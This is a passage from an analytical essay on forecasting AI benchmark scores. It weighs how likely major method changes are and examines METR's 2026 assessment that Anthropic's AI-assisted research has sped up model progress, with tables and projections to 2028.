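| 8 points a year, 10% yearly chance of a method change | 140 | 2.5% |
| 8 points a year, 25% yearly chance | 141 | 6.5% |
| 8 points a year, 50% yearly chance | 144 | 14% |
| Actual result | 150 | |

Even a 25% yearly chance moves the average by only about 2 points, so it would have predicted the actual score poorly. It mainly raises the chance of a high score. The plain trend made 150 practically impossible, while the 25% version gave it a chance of about 1 in 15. For someone who has to prepare for unusually fast progress, this difference matters more than the small change in the average.

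The calculation takes the size of a method change from the reasoning models, and nobody could have known that size in June 2024. If the change begins on its actual date, 12 September, the forecast is 149, but much of that accuracy comes from hindsight. A forecaster at the time would have needed wide ranges for both the size and the date of the change.

A forecast that adds an extra chance for method changes may count the same progress twice, because the plain trend already includes many smaller improvements, such as better training text and better prompts. The extra chance should cover only larger changes.

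Researchers also disagree about how long a faster pace lasts after a method change. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and Epoch's 2025 forecast about reinforcement learning compute also predicted one. But Epoch's data for reasoning models still fit a straight line through September 2026. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argue that reasoning models improved in 2025 largely without larger training runs, which suggests that developers have more techniques left to find. This supports including some chance of another method change in forecasts, but it doesn't establish how large that chance should be.

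### Evidence of a second acceleration

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

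The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on this version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analysis choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the 1.9 figure to 1.4.

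Epoch's public scores show a similar difference between Anthropic and the whole field. The table compares the pace before and after autumn 2025, using record-setting models for the field and leading Claude models for Anthropic.

| | Before autumn 2025 (points a year) | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
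| Anthropic, ending at Claude Opus 4.8 in May | 12.9 | 16.4 | 1.3 |

These ratios are sensitive to the end date and to single models. No public model in Epoch's data had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score by mid-August, so the acceleration for all developers disappears if the later period ends then instead of in June. Most of Anthropic's acceleration comes from Fable 5, which scored nearly 5 points more than Opus 4.8 had twelve days earlier.

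The results could reflect a single jump or a lasting change of pace. The post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos Preview rose above the trend because it was a larger model, trained with more compute. If so, later models could fall back towards the earlier pace. Blogger thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* agrees that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

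Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, to remove confidential information that could help competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reservations from METR. METR's index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like an acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of the analysis.

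These uncertainties make little difference to forecasts a few months ahead, because the possible trends won't have had time to diverge. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models gives about 170 for January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. Starting from Fable 5's score and extending the average pace since GPT-4, 11.2 points a year, gives 169. That average includes the slow year of 2023 and is lower than the current pace, so a forecast that averages over past changes can now be lower than one that extends the recent trend.

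Over longer periods the choice matters much more. Starting from Fable 5's 162.5 points in June 2026, the forecasts for June 2028 are:

- 185 at the average pace since GPT-4;
- 191 at the current pace of reasoning models;
- 202 if the current pace rises by METR's factor of 1.4 for all developers.

If AI tools also speed up the discovery of methods, the yearly chance of a method change should rise. Doubling the rate of discovery would turn a 25% yearly chance into about 44%. This is only a possibility, because METR measured progress on benchmarks, not how often researchers found new methods. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the yearly chance will stay at its past value.
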